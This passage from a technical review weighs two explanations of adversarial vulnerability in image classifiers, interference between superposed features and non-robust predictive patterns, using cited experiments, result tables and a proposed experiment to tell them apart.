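| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

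PGD nearly tripled the count in the last stage, as one would expect if it works by activating many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may need more features to describe any unfamiliar activations. Repeating the count with shuffled perturbations would show whether the increase depends on the direction of the attack.

### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) calculated which perturbation an attacker should choose and compared it with the one PGD found. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input to $m$ numbers, $h=W_e x$, and computes the logit of class $c$ as $w_c^{\top}h$.

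A perturbation $\delta$ changes the lead of class $t$ over class $s$ by $(w_t-w_s)^{\top}W_e\,\delta$. For a fixed L2 size, this change is largest when

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s).$$

In the trained networks, the direction that encodes evidence for a class nearly matches the direction $w_c$ used to read it out. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class $c$ in proportion to $w_c^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$. This change is zero for every class except $s$ and $t$ if all the class directions are at right angles, but if they overlap, the attack also changes the evidence for unrelated classes.

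The cosine similarity between the predicted and PGD perturbations was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with 0.00 for random directions. Much of this strong agreement follows from the setup. PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the gradient of the lead is exactly the predicted direction, whether or not the classes overlap. The high similarity therefore confirms that the formula describes the attack, but other tests are needed to show that the overlaps make the attack possible.

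Changing the number of dimensions provides such a test. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned directions at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each tested size produced no adversarial example. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one, which Stevinson and colleagues could recompute from the evidence. They also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured accuracy under attack:

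| Width | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Accuracy fell steeply as the classes became more crowded. Adding classes at a fixed width also makes the task harder, so the rows do not isolate the effect of overlap perfectly. But together with the absence of adversarial examples when the directions are at right angles, they are good evidence that superposition is enough to cause adversarial weakness in this task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient. It cannot be necessary in general, since a linear classifier with a single direction can misclassify points much closer to an image than typical noise would move it.

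The overlaps also explain when an attack on one network works on another. If the second network has the same arrangement of directions, rotated by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, its best perturbation is

$$(QW_e)^{\top}(Qw_t-Qw_s)=W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s),$$

the same as for the first. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks from different random starting weights on data with three kinds of correlation between the inputs. With independent inputs, the networks arranged their classes differently and only 5 percent of attacks transferred. When inputs were active in pairs, 33 percent transferred. When all the classes formed a ring in which neighbors tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 percent transferred.

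### Tests on image classifiers

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues mainly used vision transformers, with a narrow linear layer of $m$ units inserted just before the class scores (logits). For each successful attack, they computed two lists with one entry for each class except the original and target classes, where the lists would agree almost by definition. The first list contains the overlaps $w_c^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$, and the second contains gradient-based estimates of how far the perturbation moves each logit. They repeated the test on a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and found the same pattern. The table gives the average correlation between the two lists.

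| Network and dataset | $m/k=0.2$ | $m/k=0.3$ | $m/k=0.5$ | $m/k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

In one transformer, for example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also made "horse" less likely and "ship" more likely. The correlations show that the overlaps partly predict such side effects in both kinds of network. But part of the correlation is unavoidable, because both lists multiply the same class directions by a vector with $m$ entries. The estimated change in logit $c$ is $w_c^{\top}J\delta$, where $J$ is the Jacobian from the pixels to the narrow layer. When $m=2$, a successful attack has to move roughly toward the target and has few other directions in which to differ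 from the prediction. The correlation shows how an attack appears in the last layer, but not whether the overlap there made the network vulnerable.

A better test is whether a network becomes more robust when its classes have more room. The results for the transformers on CIFAR-10 suggest otherwise, at least for the last layer:

| Units in the narrow layer | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | PGD, limit 2/255 |
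|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Widening the layer from 2 to 10 units reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack hardly changed. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that adversarial weakness is not just a result of low capacity, because accuracy on corrupted images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. These results are also evidence against overlap between classes as the main cause in these networks. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, since the experiment did not change those layers. The attack also left accuracy close to the 10 percent expected from guessing, so a weaker attack might reveal a difference. The test still needs to be repeated on a convolutional network.

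Another of their results casts doubt on reconstruction error as a measure of superposition. In networks without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced the number of principal components needed to explain 95 percent of the variance from 29 to 6, while the correlation between overlaps and attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Activations with fewer components should be easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct, so the error could fall even as interference between classes grows.

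### Predictive patterns that people do not notice

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) propose a rival explanation. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label in both training images and new ones. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any such pattern, whether or not people can see it, and an attacker can reverse the pattern with a small change to the image.

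Suppose, as an invented example, that each of 3,072 pixel values is shifted by 0.002 in one direction for class +1 and in the other for class −1, and also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Nobody could see the shift, but a classifier that adds up all the values, with signs matching the pattern, identifies the class 87 percent of the time. An attacker who changes each value by 0.004 reverses the pattern and lowers accuracy to 13 percent, even though the classifier reads a single feature and so has no superposition.

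For labels $y=\pm1$ and a feature $f$ scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, Ilyas and colleagues measure usefulness without and with an attacker as

$$\mathbb E\,[y\,f(x)]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big].$$

A useful, non-robust feature has a positive value on the left and a negative one on the right. In the example, the values are 0.74 and −0.74.

Their main evidence is an experiment with labels that look wrong:

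1. Take each training image and choose a target class, for example "dog" for a picture of a cat.
2. Use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes a trained network answer "dog". The picture still looks like a cat.
3. Label the perturbed picture "dog".
4. Train a new network on these pictures only, and test it on the original test images with their correct labels.

They chose the target class either at random for each image or by a fixed rule, such as "every cat becomes a dog". The table shows accuracy on the original test images. Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into a few broad ones.

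| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random target classes | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, target classes by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new networks learned to recognize real dogs after training on pictures that looked like other things. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the class of ordinary images. If the perturbations had exploited only accidental flaws of the original network, the new networks should have done no better than chance.

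The random version has a loophole because PGD may add a faint trace of an ordinary dog feature. Since the visible objects are unrelated to the labels, even a faint trace helps predict the label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) explains that the fixed rule closes this loophole. Under that rule, the shape of a cat reliably goes with the label "dog", so a network that relied on shape would call real cats dogs and get nearly every test image wrong. The 43.7 percent accuracy is more impressive given how misleading shape is under this rule.

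In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues created training data that contained mainly the features of an adversarially trained network. For each original image, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until its penultimate-layer activations in that network matched those of the original. Ordinary training on these pictures produced networks that were accurate and considerably more robust than usual. When they made the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the new networks were accurate but had almost no robustness. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the training data must influence adversarial weakness.

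Not every adversarial example fits this explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others, and from which new networks could not learn to classify well. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" because they reflect blind spots of one particular set of weights. Engstrom and colleagues agree that these bugs exist and claim only that removing them would not be enough to make a network robust.

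### How each side explains the other's evidence

Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the relabeled pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. To make a cat look like a dog to the network, the attack slightly activates many features that overlap with "dog". A new network learns to associate this combination with the label "dog". If its features overlap in a similar way, a real dog activates much the same direction, and the network classifies it correctly.

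This requires the old and new networks to have similar overlaps. Correlations in the data can produce that similarity, since Stevinson and colleagues found that networks trained on strongly correlated inputs arranged their features alike. It is harder to explain why five different architectures could learn from perturbations made for one ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these perturbations were also fooled most often by attacks on the ResNet-50. Shared overlaps might explain this, but shared predictive patterns would too, with fewer assumptions.

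The non-robust features account can explain why adversarial training reduces superposition. If the training stops a network from using fragile features, fewer features remain to share the same dimensions, so they overlap less. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects the two accounts in this way, partly using synthetic data designed to contain both robust and non-robust features. The features that networks dropped had interfered more on average than those they retained, and the retained features mostly formed nearly antipodal pairs. Networks may therefore drop a feature because it is fragile, because it interferes with others, or for both reasons.

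The account less easily explains the results from the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues. The correct answer in that task depends only on known sums of evidence, so the data contain no hidden pattern for an attacker to reverse. Networks were still vulnerable when their classes overlapped, but not when the classes were at right angles. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability in one artificial case, just as a faint pattern is enough in the example with 3,072 pixel values. Neither case shows how much each cause contributes in a network trained on photographs.

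Some well-known facts about adversarial examples do not help to decide between the two accounts. Both can explain why attacks transfer between networks. Both also predict that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, either because the network loses useful features or because it loses the capacity to represent them.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness by how much a small change to the image can alter its value. Stevinson and colleagues disagree, arguing that the same feature can be robust if its direction is at right angles to the directions that decide the class, and fragile if it interferes with them.

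### An experiment to separate the two explanations

A decisive test would vary the overlap between feature directions independently of the faint patterns. A tester could generate images from a known list of visible features and add a faint pattern, as in the example with 3,072 pixel values. The pattern would predict the label in half of the datasets and appear equally often in every class in the rest. The tester would then train convolutional networks on each kind of dataset, some with narrow layers and others with wide layers and a penalty on overlapping feature directions.

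| Faint pattern | Overlap | If interference is the cause | If non-robust features are the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label | High | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| Predicts the label | Low | robust | vulnerable |
| Predicts nothing | High | vulnerable | robust |
| Predicts nothing | Low | robust | robust |

The two middle rows distinguish between the explanations. If the networks in both rows are vulnerable, each cause is sufficient by itself, and the distances to the nearest errors show which has the larger effect. If the networks in the last row are vulnerable too, there must be another cause.

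The comparison is fair only if the networks in all four rows are about equally accurate on clean images. The tester should also confirm that the low-overlap networks still use the faint pattern, for example by reversing it and checking that their answers change. If the penalty on overlap removed the pattern from the network, greater robustness would fit both explanations. The tester should measure errors under Gaussian noise as well, because a network that makes fewer of them usually takes a larger perturbation to fool, whatever the cause.

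The relabeling experiment can then be repeated with attacks on the networks in the third row, the fixed rule, and new networks of a different architecture. If the new networks classify ordinary images no better than chance, the attacks exploited overlaps specific to the original network. If they do well, the overlaps must be similar across architectures, which would directly support Gorton and Lewis's explanation of the original relabeling result.
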